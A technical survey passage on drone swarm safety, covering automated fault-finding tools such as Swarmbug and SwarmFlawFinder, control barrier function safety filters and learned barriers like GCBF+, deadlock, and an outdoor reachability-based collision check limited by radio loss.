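One drone's swerve to avoid an obstacle can cause another drone to crash. *Swarmbug* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated case in which a leader and three followers fly in a diamond. A moving obstacle approaches follower 1, which swerves away and ends up close to follower 3. The obstacle then heads for follower 3, whose program adds up the movements needed to keep away from the obstacle, keep away from follower 1, keep away from follower 2, and hold the formation. These movements largely cancel, so follower 3 hardly moves and the obstacle hits it.

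Follower 1 avoided the obstacle successfully, and each of the four demands was sensible. A test with one drone and one obstacle would not have revealed the failure. Reynolds found the same weakness in simple sums of requests, except that here one drone's correct reaction triggers the failure in another.

False information can spread in a similar way. Under the repulsion rule above, if a neighbour reports a position 10 metres nearer than its true one and g is 0.5, a drone within repulsion range flies away up to 5 m/s faster than it should. It may then head for a building or for a third drone, which will react to this real movement. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) studied this effect with SwarmFuzz, a program that searches for cases in which false satellite positions for one drone cause others to veer off course. Checking each drone's health separately would not reveal the danger, because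 the drone at risk has no fault of its own.

### Searching for failures automatically

Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, found little research on how to test swarms. They also found little evidence that swarms are dependable by nature, which some engineers have assumed because the group can carry on after losing members. They proposed an evolutionary search for environments that expose faults. The search rewards failure, which reverses Vásárhelyi and colleagues' method.

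#### Swarmbug

Swarmbug starts with a crash in simulation and looks for settings that would have prevented it. It removes one object at a time, such as an obstacle or another drone, and reruns the flight. The change in a drone's path measures how much the object influenced that drone, which Jung and colleagues call the "degree of causal contribution". Swarmbug then varies the swarm's settings to strengthen or weaken the influence that led to the crash, and tests promising values from many starting positions.

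Jung and colleagues tested it on four published algorithms: Adaptive Swarm, Swarmlab, Fly-by-logic and Howard's. It found seven fixes for four faulty configurations, and the developers of three of the algorithms confirmed the faults and the fixes.

A fix counted as valid if about 90% of its test runs succeeded, so a valid fix was not necessarily safe, and six of the seven still failed in some runs. The seventh doubled the distance at which Adaptive Swarm's drones reacted to objects, from 0.3 to 0.6 metres, and succeeded in all 4,199 runs. Another fix for the same algorithm succeeded in 96% of runs, but it reduced crashes partly by limiting progress, as the drones often stalled or flew backwards when they noticed an obstacle, even a distant one.

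Jung and colleagues also flew six miniature quadcopters in a laboratory. The flight succeeded with a reaction distance of 0.6 metres. For comparison, they chose a distance of 0.4 metres by hand. It passed all 200 simulated runs, but two of the followers collided in the real flight.

Two hundred successful runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% (again at 95% confidence), and 4,199 successful runs lower that limit to about 0.07%. Both figures apply only to the simulator. The real drones wobbled around their planned paths, and more simulated runs without that wobble might never have revealed the problem.

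#### SwarmFlawFinder

In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues search for previously unseen crashes by adding one or more outside drones to a simulated mission and varying where those drones start and how they move around the swarm. A mission fails if it takes more than twice its usual time, or if a member of the swarm hits an object or another member. Crashes into an outside drone don't count, because the aim is to expose errors in the swarm's decisions. Because the mission has a time limit, both requirements are safety properties.

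Software testers often guide a search by how much of the program's code has run. This works badly for swarms, which repeat the same loop throughout the flight. A few tests run nearly all the code, and flights differ mainly in the numbers passing through it. SwarmFlawFinder therefore uses the degree of causal contribution again. If a test produces a new pattern of influence between the drones and the objects around them, the next test is a slight variation of it; otherwise, the next test is very different.

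Jung and colleagues looked for software to test in 44 papers and 29 public code collections. They found 46 algorithms with available code, but only 26 would run. Of these, 22 had no real cooperation between drones or could not include an outside object, which left four.

| Algorithm | Task | Drones in the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly to a destination in formation | 4 |
| SocraticSwarm | Search an area together | 8 |
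| Sciadro | Search for scattered targets | 10 |
| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 |

SwarmFlawFinder found 42 flaws in 24 hours of testing per algorithm. The developers acknowledged all of them and confirmed 34 of the proposed fixes. Some flaws were simple omissions, such as SocraticSwarm's failure to check for crashed drones, which meant it could assign a task to one and then wait for it indefinitely. Others came from how an algorithm balanced competing demands. In Adaptive Swarm, the pull on a stray drone to rejoin the group grew with distance until it outweighed the push away from a wall, and the drone flew into the wall. In SocraticSwarm, drones avoided outside objects so strongly that they hit each other.

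Repairing one flaw could expose another. Limiting the pull in Adaptive Swarm kept drones off the wall but often left the swarm stuck, so the algorithm needed a second repair. When Jung and colleagues applied all of the algorithm's fixes together, two conflicted, and the researchers had to adjust the values by hand. A team that changes one setting after a failure should therefore repeat its earlier tests.

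Each of the 42 flaws comes with a run that shows the failure, and one such run is enough to refute a claim that the software always works in the simulator. The total depends on the time limit, the number of drones and the kinds of disturbance tried, and it is not an estimate of how often a swarm would fail in normal use. After each repair, Jung and colleagues searched for another 24 hours and did not see the repaired flaw again. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, but other flaws may remain, including in swarms of other sizes. Unlike a completed model check, these searches test only a sample of possible runs, but they use more realistic models.

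#### Newer searches

Much recent work aims to make the search more efficient. Measuring causal contribution requires an extra simulation for each object removed, so a single test of 15 drones and one outsider needs at least 16 more. *RSFuzz* (2024), published at a software engineering conference in 2025, criticises this method as imprecise and computationally demanding, and instead guides its search by robustness, which generally means how far a run is from breaking a requirement. For □ (d ≥ 2 m), the robustness of a run is the smallest value that d − 2 m reaches. A run in which the closest approach between two drones is 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and a negative score is a violation. The search can then concentrate on near misses, whereas SwarmFlawFinder looks for unfamiliar behaviour. Near misses are a natural guide to collisions, but a search that relies on them too heavily could overlook a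 failure that begins in an apparently safe flight.

Another approach is to make the surroundings harder. The thesis *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* combines the ideas behind Swarmbug and SwarmFlawFinder with a third system that generates tests for swarm algorithms. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* addresses false positions and proposes two more search programs, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary, to find faults that spread from one drone to others.

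Dedicated collision-avoidance rules can fail in this way too. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* presents Raven, which searches for small errors in shared data that have large effects. Raven's tests of two collision-avoidance rules, ORCA and GLAS, in two simulators and on miniature quadcopters revealed five design flaws. A single false item of data could push robots off course or make them collide. In ORCA, each of two approaching robots does half the avoiding. There is a proof that ORCA keeps robots apart for a set time if, among other conditions, each robot knows where the others are and how fast they are moving.

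## Safety filters that keep drones apart

A safety filter works during the flight rather than searching for failures before take-off. It sits between the swarm's control program and the motors, and changes a planned command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft within a bound. The control program can be anything from Reynolds's three rules to a neural network, because the filter needs only the command the program produces.

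Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, developed a widely used filter for groups of robots. With ordinary collision avoidance, robots that crowd together spend most of their time dodging one another. This filter changes their commands only when a collision is close. They prove that it prevents collisions for robots that move in a plane and can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit.

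### How fast two drones may approach each other

Let d be the distance between drones i and j, D the minimum separation, and w the closing speed, which is the rate at which d shrinks. Drone i can brake at up to aᵢ and drone j at up to aⱼ. If both brake fully, the closing speed reaches zero after w/(aᵢ + aⱼ) seconds. Its average over that time is w/2, so the distance shrinks by w²/(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)). The distance that remains must be at least D, which gives

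w ≤ √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)).

Suppose two drones can each brake at 5 m/s², are 6 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The limit on w is then √(2 × 10 × 5), or 10 m/s. It falls to about 4.5 m/s when they are 2 metres apart, and to zero at 1 metre. Sideways motion doesn't count towards w, because it only carries the drones round each other.

In a safety filter, the braking curve is a hard limit. The Budapest flock's braking curve came from the same physics, but it shaped only one of several terms, and the others could outweigh it.

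### From a speed limit to a command

The difference between the permitted and the actual closing speed is

h = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)) − w.

A pair is in the safe set when h is zero or more. Waiting until h reaches zero would leave the drones no choice but full braking, so the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh³,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A large h may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks much faster, and at zero h may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the rule allows, its value after t seconds is h₀/√(1 + 2γh₀²t), where h₀ is the starting value, and this never reaches zero. A pair that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, which makes the set invariant. If a gust pushes h below zero, the right-hand side becomes positive and the rule requires h to rise again.

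A function like h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the aircraft can carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule.

To turn the rule into a command, take two drones flying head-on and write u for the rate at which their closing speed grows. Differentiating h gives

u ≤ γh³ − (aᵢ + aⱼ)w / √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)).

The right side depends only on the drones' current positions and speeds, so at any moment it is a fixed number. The accelerations appear only on the left, and only to the first power, so the limit is linear in them. Sideways motion adds a term on the right but leaves the limit linear.

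With the numbers of the example, γ at 0.5 and the effort shared equally, the limit works out as follows:

| Closing speed | h | Limit on each drone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 4 m/s | None in practice |
| 7 m/s | 3 m/s | May speed up towards the other by at most 3.25 m/s² |
| 8 m/s | 2 m/s | Must brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 9 m/s | 1 m/s | Must brake at 4.25 m/s² or more |
| 10 m/s | 0 | Must brake at 5 m/s², its maximum |

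Each neighbour rules out some of a drone's possible accelerations, and those that remain form a polygon. The filter picks the point in the polygon nearest to the planned command û by minimising |u − û|², where u now stands for the drone's own acceleration. This is a quadratic program, since it has a squared objective and linear limits, and a computer can solve it in milliseconds. If the planned command is already in the polygon, the filter leaves it unchanged. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a drone that planned to accelerate at 3 m/s² towards its neighbour and 1 m/s² sideways would instead brake at 2 m/s² and keep its sideways acceleration.

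### Letting each drone compute its own correction

One quadratic program for the whole swarm needs a central computer with every drone's position. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dividing each pair's limit between the two drones in proportion to their maximum braking, so that drone i, with maximum braking aᵢ, takes the share aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ). If two drones can brake at 6 and 2 m/s² and must together brake at 4, they brake at 3 and 1. The shares add up to the pair's limit, so the pair is safe as long as both drones keep to their own share. Each drone needs the other's position, velocity and maximum braking, but not its planned actions.

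The same team had tried this division on a mixed group of one Magellan Pro and three Khepera III robots. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) had each robot estimate the missing values itself when a neighbour's dynamics were unknown.

A drone can also ignore neighbours beyond a certain distance. For the example's braking limits and γ, and a top speed of 10 m/s, the 2017 formula puts that distance at about 28 metres. The number of limits per drone therefore stops growing with the swarm. On a laptop, the central program took 238 milliseconds per update for 100 robots, while the divided version took 8.

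Without central coordination, the filter has to be more cautious and intervene earlier. When 20 simulated robots swapped places across a circle, they moved much more slowly through the crowd in the middle.

### Trials on robots and quadcopters

Wang and colleagues tested the divided filter on wheeled robots whose control programs would have made them collide without it. Eight Khepera robots swapped places in a small area, each heading straight for its goal until the filter intervened, and all eight arrived. In another test, five robots followed a leader past fixed obstacles, and the filter distorted their formation near each obstacle.

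The filter also protects a laboratory where outside researchers run their own programs on shared robots over the internet. It suits this job because nobody has to inspect the visitors' code for collisions. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes ten of the laboratory's robots swapping positions under the filter.

A quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so the formula for wheeled robots doesn't fit it directly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness*, therefore filter the planned path and let the aircraft track the corrected one. Their limit applies to the fourth derivative of position, which relates directly to thrust and torque. They also replace the circle around each drone with a vertically stretched box, because the downward airflow from one quadcopter can destabilise another below it. They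 suggest setting the box's height by flying one quadcopter over another and finding the separation at which the lower one loses stability.

Five palm-sized Crazyflie quadcopters flew with a minimum separation of 25 centimetres. Four hovered in a square with sides of about 35 centimetres, and the fifth was commanded to fly straight through. The gaps were too narrow for the planned paths, so the filter changed the paths, and the fifth drone got through in 3.4 seconds. It also passed through a ring of four drones that turned once every four seconds.

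These flights are demonstrations with no count of repeated trials, and they relied on indoor cameras to supply the drones' positions 50 times a second. Most of the confidence in the filter therefore has to come from the proof.

### When no command is permitted

Two drones alone can always obey the limit for their pair, because it never requires more than full braking, but three drones may not be able to oby all their limits at once. Suppose one drone hovers in a narrow corridor while two others fly towards it from opposite sides at 7.2 m/s, each 6 metres away. With braking limits of 5 m/s² and a minimum separation of 1 metre, every pair passes the test. But each outer drone needs 5.2 metres to stop, which leaves it 0.8 metres from the middle one. As they close in, the middle drone's limits require it to back away from both at once, so the quadratic program has no solution.

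Wang and colleagues respond with emergency braking, a simple case of switching to a backup controller. A robot with no permitted command brakes fully until it stops, and remains stopped until a permitted command exists.

The original limit does not guarantee that such braking is safe. Suppose two drones fly in line at 10 m/s, and the front one can brake at 10 m/s² but the rear one only at 2.5. Their closing speed is zero, so the limit allows them to fly 1 metre apart. If both brake fully, the front drone stops in 5 metres, the rear one needs 20, and they collide. The team therefore derived a stricter limit, which keeps the two robots' entire braking paths apart. In this example it requires a gap of 21 metres, although 16 would be enough.

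In a simulation of two robots passing each other, the stricter filter intervened for 5.4 seconds and the original for 4.5 seconds. The underlying argument assumes that both robots start braking at the same moment, and does not cover the case where one brakes while the other carries on.

Wang and colleagues proved that a permitted command always exists for quadcopters if the motors have unlimited power, because the distance between every pair of drones grows if they all accelerate hard enough away from a common centre. To handle the limits of real motors, the team slows the planned flight whenever a drone falls behind it. In one simulation, this reduced the steepest tilt from 70 to 25 degrees. They had no proof that this method always brings the commands within the motors' limits.

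A newer approach lets the program break a limit slightly. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) prove that the breach in their method has a fixed maximum, and they enlarge the required separation to cover it. Part of the breach comes from finite braking power, and no penalty in the program can remove that part.

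In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) retested the 2017 filter with emergency braking in simulated crowds. Nearly all the robots avoided collisions, but few reached their goals, because they kept having to brake. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions came from the simulation's discrete time steps, since the proof assumes continuous correction. Another possible cause is that they combined emergency braking with the original limit instead of the stricter one.

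### Learning the barrier

Deriving a barrier by hand is hard for aircraft with complicated motion, and a separate limit for each pair of drones does not account for the squeeze in the corridor. GCBF+ (from "graph control barrier function") therefore trains a neural network to compute a single barrier value for each drone from all its neighbours. Each drone is a node in the graph, linked to the drones and obstacle points within its sensing range. The network accepts any number of links and gives neighbours less weight the closer they are to the edge of the range, so the barrier value does not jump when a drone enters or leaves it.

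A second network learns the controller. For most of the vehicle models, training repeats these steps:

1. Fly eight simulated drones with the current controller.
2. Label a drone's situation safe if it avoids collisions for the next 32 time steps (about a second), and unsafe if it is already in a collision. Leave the rest unlabelled, because a drone may be clear of its neighbours but too fast to stop.
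3. Adjust the barrier network so that its value is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones, and never falls faster than the rule allows.
4. Adjust the controller to match the answer of a quadratic program that uses the current barrier.

GCBF+ trains a controller to imitate a safety filter. Training takes about three hours on a desktop computer, and afterwards each drone needs only the controller, which fits in 1.5 megabytes. Imitating a filter is weaker than running one, because no quadratic program runs in flight to check the controller's commands against the barrier.

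#### From eight drones to a thousand

Zhang and colleagues trained with eight drones and tested with up to 1,024.

| Test | Drones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with 128 obstacles, simple motion models | 256 and 1,024 | More than 98% reached their goals without a collision |
| Simulation in more crowded space | More than 1,000 | More than 80% avoided collisions |
| Real flights, swapping places | 6, in 32 trials | No collisions |
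| Real flights, swapping places among fixed obstacles | 6, in 8 trials | Every trial succeeded |

They also flew up to eight Crazyflies at once in the swapping task, had drones avoid an obstacle that a person moved around, and landed drones on moving ground robots.

The percentages are shares of individual drones, so a safety rate of 80% among 1,024 drones means that about 200 collided, whereas the specification □ (d ≥ D) fails after a single collision. The simulated drones also kept flying after they collided, so the figures leave out the damage that wreckage would do to others. With the more realistic, nonlinear motion models, GCBF+ brought only somewhat more than 55% of drones to their goals without a collision, though it still did much better than the alternatives. A leading method based on trial-and-error learning brought almost every drone to its goal, but with many more collisions.

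With no collisions in 32 flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. One laptop simulated the drones' obstacle sensors and computed all their commands using positions from an indoor tracking system. The flights therefore tested the learned decisions on real aircraft but did not test outdoor sensing or radio.

#### Proved or only tested?

Zhang and colleagues prove that any barrier function keeps a swarm of any size safe if it meets three conditions. The function must satisfy its rule in every state, its safe set must contain no collisions, and it must change smoothly as neighbours come and go. The proof works because only a limited number of neighbours can fit within a drone's sensing range without colliding.

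Nobody has proved that the trained network meets these conditions, so the evidence that GCBF+ is safe comes from tests. Training penalises violations only in the situations it samples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification of their networks is "difficult, if not impossible", since no known method for verifying neural networks is fast in every case.

Some learned barriers have been formally verified. Bhave and Khound (2026) report in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that each of those efforts verified one barrier for one fixed environment, and that shared barriers such as GCBF+ remain unverified. They propose learning a barrier for one obstacle and reusing it for all others. Their theorem gives the conditions under which a check for one obstacle covers all obstacles on every map, as long as some command satisfies all the limits at once. So far they have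 checked their own network only on samples, so that check gives a statistical estimate.

Recent successors have mostly widened the range of robots and tasks. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) removes the need for a known motion model and for a ready-made controller that steers toward the goal. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, work with mixed teams of ground robots. Their network receives a description of the speeds and directions each robot could reach within a short time, so new types of robot can join the team without retraining. The researchers tested this on physical robots. An earlier method gave the network only a label for each type of robot, which doesn't help with types absent from training.

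For a drone swarm near people, learning is probably best used at present to propose commands, which a hand-derived filter then corrects. *LEARN* (2025) does this for small quadcopters by wrapping the 2017 formula around a learned controller. The proof then depends on a formula that an engineer can inspect, though conflicting limits are still a problem.

### Safe drones that never arrive

Suppose two drones meet exactly head-on, each with a command to fly forward. The nearest command the filter permits is to stay in place, so both stop forever. Engineers call this deadlock. The safety property □ (d ≥ D) holds throughout, but the liveness property ◇ arrived fails for both drones.

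Wang and colleagues' method detects a deadlock when a robot is stationary although its planned command is not zero. If one limit blocks the robot, the method nudges the planned command to the left. If two limits block it, the method loosens the left one and tightens the right one. Every robot gives way to its left, so the robots circle clockwise round each other. Random nudges might leave them blocking one another again.

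This doesn't always work. A robot with no room to move stays put. Robots can also keep moving without ever arriving, which engineers call livelock.

Learning has not solved the problem either. In GCBF+, the share of drones that reach their goals falls as the space gets more crowded. Zhang and colleagues think deadlock is a likely reason, because the simple controller that steers towards the goal cannot resolve it. Drones that do arrive can be very late. In a simulation with 1,024 drones, about 90% arrived within ten times the time they would have needed without collision avoidance. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ to carry out missions specified in temporal logic, but leaves obstacles out of its tests with increasing numbers of drones because of these deadlocks.

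Several newer methods try to act before the drones stop. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) detects a symmetrical approach from the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity, then makes the smallest change of speed that lets one pass ahead of the other. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) computes an indicator of when a robot needs help, so normal control continues the rest of the time.

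Rostomyan and colleagues go further by ruling out deadlock in the design. They use a table of numbers to set how readily each robot yields to each of the others, and prove that deadlock cannot occur if the table and the robots' ordinary controllers meet certain conditions. Their simulations include robots that fail. This is the most convincing of the replies, but it gives up some of the original filter's appeal. That filter can work with any control program because it uses no information about the task, which is also why it cannot ensure that the task gets done.

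### Late measurements and weak brakes

Like the proof for circling aircraft, the 2017 proof assumes exact and current measurements. In the earlier example, the filter lets two drones close at 10 m/s when they are 6 metres apart. If that distance was measured 0.2 seconds ago, the true distance is only 4 metres. The drones need 5 metres to stop, so they collide even though both obey the filter.

An engineer can subtract the possible error from the distance. If the closing speed is steady, the delay is τ and the position errors add up to at most e, the limit becomes

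w ≤ √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D − wτ − e)).

A delay of 0.2 seconds and a combined error of 2 metres reduce the permitted speed in the example from 10 to 6 m/s. As with larger discs for circling aircraft, the delay and the error must have known maximums. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* instead allows for uncertain measurements and motion by guaranteeing safety with a chosen probability. For a large swarm, that probability must be very high because a small risk for each pair adds up over thousands of pairs.

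Learned barriers also need a margin. *CN-CBF* (2026) reports that a delivery robot's barrier value dipped slightly below zero while the robot was avoiding pedestrians, because of noisy measurements and an imperfect motion model. A small buffer around each obstacle prevented a collision. The same method steered a Crazyflie drone past five moving obstacles in a test where two hand-derived barriers failed.

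The assumed braking limits can also be wrong. As Bhave and Khound point out, a drone that approaches an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust, so gravity sets the maximum. From above, it can brake with any thrust it doesn't need to stay up. When they gave a learned barrier no information about the direction of approach, their simulated aircraft flew into obstacles. A formula with one braking limit per drone has to use that drone's lowest limit across all directions.

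Wind can reduce that value further. The Docklands drones already at full power had almost no ability left to brake against it, so a filter that still assumed 5 m/s² would have let them approach other drones too fast to stop in time.

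## Eight drones that check each other in flight

Wang and colleagues tested their quadcopter filter indoors, where cameras supplied every position. Phillips and colleagues tested a different kind of check outdoors, on eight quadcopters with ordinary satellite positioning and cheap radios. Their check stops a drone when the space it may enter overlaps a neighbour's and does not change its commands before then, whereas a barrier condition limits a drone's commands throughout the flight.

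Such tests are rare. In the same team's survey, only 1% of papers, or about three, reported flying more than three drones outdoors. The team sampled papers from the last five years of four robotics and control conferences, so the survey leaves out work published only in journals. Larger groups also need more room. Ideus (2023), in *Student of NSRI*, reports that the team's laboratory flies up to three drones at a netted outdoor site and takes four or more to a farm.

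### From a position to a box

A drone's reachable set contains every state (here, its position and velocity) that it could be in at some moment within a given time. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, give a definition that amounts to

R = {ψ(x₀, u, d, t) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, d ∈ D, 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

X₀ holds the states the drone may be in now, U the commands it may follow, and D the disturbances that may act on it, such as wind. T is the horizon, or how far into the future R extends, and ψ gives the state after t seconds. If R contains no unsafe state, the drone is safe until T.

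For most vehicles nobody can compute R exactly, so engineers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. The excess can cause false alarms but not missed collisions. Phillips and colleagues use a box, which is a lowest and a highest value for each position coordinate and each velocity.

They compute the box with a method called face-lifting. It starts with a small box around the measured state, wide enough to cover the measurement error. It then pushes each face outwards for one time step, at the highest speed that any state near that face could have.

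Long steps overestimate how far a drone travels. If a drone accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² for four seconds, with no measurement errors, it travels 16 metres and ends at 8 m/s. A single four-second step applies that final speed throughout and puts the front face at 32 metres. Two steps give 24 metres, four give 20 and eight give 18. The program therefore starts with one four-second step, then keeps halving the step and recalculating for as long as it has time.

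Each halving roughly doubles the computing time and improves the box less than the one before. The team allowed 5 milliseconds, because after about 4 milliseconds further passes shrank the box by no more than the assumed position error. In the first round of flights, the program started another pass whenever any time remained, and it sometimes ran for 16 milliseconds. The team then changed the program to predict how long the next pass would take, which reduced the worst case to 5.3 milliseconds.

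### Twice a second

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed the original version of the check and ran it on simulated quadcopters. In the outdoor version, each drone repeats these steps every half-second:

1. Compute a box for the next four seconds.
2. Broadcast the box, with the time at which it was computed.
3. Decode each box that arrives, and discard any whose four seconds have run out.
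4. Test the remaining boxes for overlap with its own.

Two boxes overlap only if their position intervals overlap on all three axes, so the test needs just a few comparisons. If the drone finds an overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. The drone decides to stop without a central computer. The team had tried a centralised version, but the radios were too unreliable.

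| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Horizon | 4 s |
| Checking period | 0.5 s |
| Top speed | 10 m/s |
| Assumed position error | 1.5 m |
| Assumed velocity error | 1.5 m/s |

The horizon came from simulations in which four seconds was enough to detect a collision at top speed and stop. The simulations did not model radio delay or loss realistically, so they could not show how well the check would work with the real radio.

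### All eight to one point

In the main test, the drones tracked a ground target over an area of 7,800 square metres, all at the same altitude. The ground station then ordered them all to the same latitude, longitude and altitude, as a faulty swarm controller might. As the drones sped up towards the point, their boxes grew and began to overlap. The drones braked and hovered, and the boxes shrank. After the all-clear, they resumed the mission.

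Phillips and colleagues report that the drones detected every attempt to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened, and that no drones collided. The number of tests is unclear because they give 140 as both the number of attempted collisions and the total number of vehicle flights, of which the six swarm flights of eight drones account for only 48. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2% if all 140 attempts were independent, or 39% if each of the six swarm flights counts as one test.

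Sending all the drones to one point is also an easy test of the radio. Each drone has seven neighbours heading for the same place, and a box from any of them can make it stop. Even if 40% of messages go missing, the chance of losing all seven in one round is 0.16%. A drone on a collision course with a single neighbour has a 40% chance of missing that neighbour's message in the same round. A better test would have sent two drones at each other while the other six kept the radio channel busy.

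### How much space a box needs

With the settings above, a drone flying at 10 m/s along one axis has a box that reaches 47.5 metres ahead, 1.5 metres behind and 7.5 metres to each side. Even a hovering drone has a box 15 metres wide, because a velocity error of 1.5 m/s adds up over four seconds.

The drone broadcasts one box for all four seconds, which doesn't show when the drone will be in each part. If one drone follows another and both fly at 10 m/s, their boxes overlap whenever the gap is less than 49 metres, even though the drones would never meet. Two drones flying head-on set off the alarm when they are 95 metres apart, but the test area, if it was square, was only 88 metres across.

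Phillips and colleagues argue that their boxes let drones fly closer together than the collision-avoidance systems of crewed aircraft do. That is plausible for slow drones, but at top speed the check would rule out close formations. We don't know how often the check raises false alarms in ordinary use, because the team planned the tracking mission without any manoeuvre that would trigger it.

Sending a separate box for each half-second would cut the 49 metres to about 19, but the message would be about eight times as long, and the drones would need to match the boxes by time. Tran and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their program produced hundreds of small boxes per drone, too many to transmit, so it sent a single box that enclosed them all.

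#### The earlier flights at Stanford

The closest earlier experiments used STARMAC, a set of quadcopters at Stanford University. Phillips and colleagues cite a study there with four vehicles. In an earlier paper, *Decentralized Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Acceleration Constrained Vehicles* (2008), Hoffmann and Tomlin had each drone broadcast its position and velocity ten times a second. Every other drone then calculated its own "avoid set", the region around it that the neighbour must stay out of for both to have room to get away. The software prevented collisions when human pilots tried to cause them.

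The avoid set depends on the drones' relative velocity, so two drones flying in line at equal speed need only the minimum separation of 2 metres. A drone must also recalculate the set for every neighbour, whereas a drone that broadcasts boxes computes only its own boxes. In one encounter at 5 m/s, the separation fell 0.1 metres below the minimum, which is less than the distance the drones covered between two updates. Hoffmann and Tomlin proved their rule safe for up to three vehicles and tested it in simulation with up to 200. They left communication delays for future work, and delay turned out to be the main difficulty in Nebraska.

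### When four messages in ten go missing

Computing took milliseconds, but a message usually took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to arrive. For each task, the table gives the range of the eight drones' longest times.

| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the box | 15–16 ms | 4.7–5.3 ms |
| Broadcast | 580–970 ms | 1,920–2,770 ms |
| Decoding one message | 0.12–0.13 ms | 0.03–0.07 ms |
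| Testing for overlap | 0.007–0.012 ms | 0.58–0.71 ms |

A box that arrives after 2.8 seconds covers only the next 1.2 seconds, and many boxes never arrived. On average, each drone received about 60% of the messages it should have, and Phillips and colleagues call this loss rate "dangerously high for any safety-critical system".

A drone sends eight boxes in four seconds. If losses are independent, the chance that a given neighbour receives none of them is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. But some of the eight would arrive too late. The boxes of the two drones flying head-on first overlap when the drones are 95 metres apart. If each can brake at 5 m/s², they need 20 metres in total to stop, so a warning has to arrive within the 3.75 seconds they take to cover the other 75 metres. With a half-second delay, six or seven messages can arrive in time, and the chance of losing them all is 0.2 to 0.4%. If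 every message took 2.8 seconds, usually only two could arrive in time, and the chance of losing both would be 16%.

Phillips and colleagues base their own calculation on five messages, since the chance that at least one of five arrives is 99%. With a horizon T and a delay τ, the first message is due to arrive T − τ seconds before the collision. Four more must fit into that time, so the checking period should be at most

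(T − τ)/4.

They print this formula with a plus sign, which would allow a slower radio to send less often. This is presumably a mistake, because their preceding equation gives a minus sign. The half-second period is within the limit of about 0.9 seconds for a 0.5-second delay, but exceeds the limit of 0.3 seconds for a 2.8-second delay. The formula also allows the fifth message to arrive at the moment of impact, leaving no time to brake.

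#### Why losses may come together

All of these percentages assume that losing one message doesn't make losing the next more likely, which is doubtful for several reasons. The drones share one radio network on a first-come, first-served basis, so a burst of traffic can delay or destroy several messages in a row. They all transmit every half second, so two drones that transmit at the same moment may do so again in the next round. A drone that is out of range or has a badly placed antenna can stay that way for seconds.

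The links may also differ in reliability. Two of the eight drones had much more variable broadcast times than the rest, despite identical hardware and software. Suppose half the links deliver 90% of their messages and the other half 30%. The average delivery rate is still 60%, but the average chance of a link losing eight messages in a row is 2.9%, 44 times what it would be if every link delivered 60%. In the extreme case, where a link either works or fails for a full four seconds, the chance is 40%. Someone could settle much of this by counting how often losses came in runs in the recorded logs.

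### Could it handle 3,968 drones?

Phillips and colleagues' maximum of 3,968 drones counts only processor time. In each checking period, a drone computes and encodes one box, then decodes and tests a box from every other drone. The largest number of drones is therefore

N = (checking period − time to compute and encode) / (time to decode and test) + 1.

Phillips and colleagues say they used the longest times from the first phase, which are 16 milliseconds to compute a box, 0.13 to decode a message and 0.012 to test for overlap, with a negligible time for encoding. With these times, the formula gives about 3,400 drones. Rounding in the table could raise this to at most about 3,550, so it does not explain the published figure. The longest times from the second phase give only about 630 drones, because the overlap test had become about 60 times slower. The paper doesn't explain this slowdown,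 which affects the result more than the improvement in computing the box.

None of these figures is a realistic swarm size, as Phillips and colleagues stress, because the radio would fail first. Eight drones together send 16 messages a second, and 40% of those were already lost. On the same channel, 630 drones would send 1,260 a second and 3,968 would send nearly 8,000. If, for example, a message is 80 bytes and the radio transmits 250,000 bits a second, each message occupies the channel for about 2.6 milliseconds. At most 195 messages then fit into half a second, even if the drones take turns perfectly and none has to relay anything.

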